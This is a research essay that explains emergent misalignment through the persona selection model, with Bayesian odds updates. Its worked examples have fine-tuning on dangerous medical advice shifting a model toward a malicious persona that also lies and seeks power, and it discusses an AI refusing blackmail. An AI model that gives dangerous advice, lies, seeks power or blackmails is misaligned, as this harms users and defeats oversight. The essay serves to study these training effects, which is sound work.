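The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects the Assistant from the characters learned in pretraining, offers one explanation of why some late training has broad effects and some has narrow ones. Each example in post-training works as evidence about which character the Assistant is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes the idea more precise:

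new odds of a good character = old odds × (chance that a good character would write the example ÷ chance that a bad one would)

Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely to give dangerous medical advice. After one example of such advice the odds are 0.9 to 1, and after two they are about 11 to 1 in favour of malice. Because a malicious character would probably also lie and seek power, the model's behaviour changes in those areas too. (Real models need thousands of examples, since each one changes the weights only slightly.)

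If the prompt asks for dangerous advice, a well-meaning character playing along might be nearly as likely to give it as a malicious one. Training on that advice would then barely change the odds between the two characters. That would explain why telling the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning reduced the damage afterwards.

The same reasoning fits *Teaching Claude Why*. An AI that refuses to blackmail someone may have good values, or may only have learned to avoid blackmail, so the refusal is weak evidence about its character. A thoughtful explanation of why blackmail is wrong is much more likely to come from an AI with good values.

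On this account, pretraining matters because it supplies the characters and sets their starting odds. But better starting odds may not protect much. If pretraining on text about good AIs raised the odds of a good character from 9:1 to 99:1, roughly one more example of dangerous advice would cancel the benefit. This could explain why such pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment.

The simple version of the theory predicts that the same reflections should work equally well early or late in training, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result. Minder and colleagues found roughly this for jailbreaks, but not for moral dilemmas. The effect of timing on moral dilemmas would need another explanation, perhaps one like Feng's, in which early text determines which features later training can build on.

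Like attachment theory, the theory is also flexible enough to explain many results after the fact. If a model behaves unexpectedly, a researcher can usually think of a character who would have behaved that way. For a stricter test, researchers could estimate, before any fine-tuning, how much more likely each example is to come from a bad character than a good one. They could then use those estimates to predict which examples will change the model's behaviour broadly.
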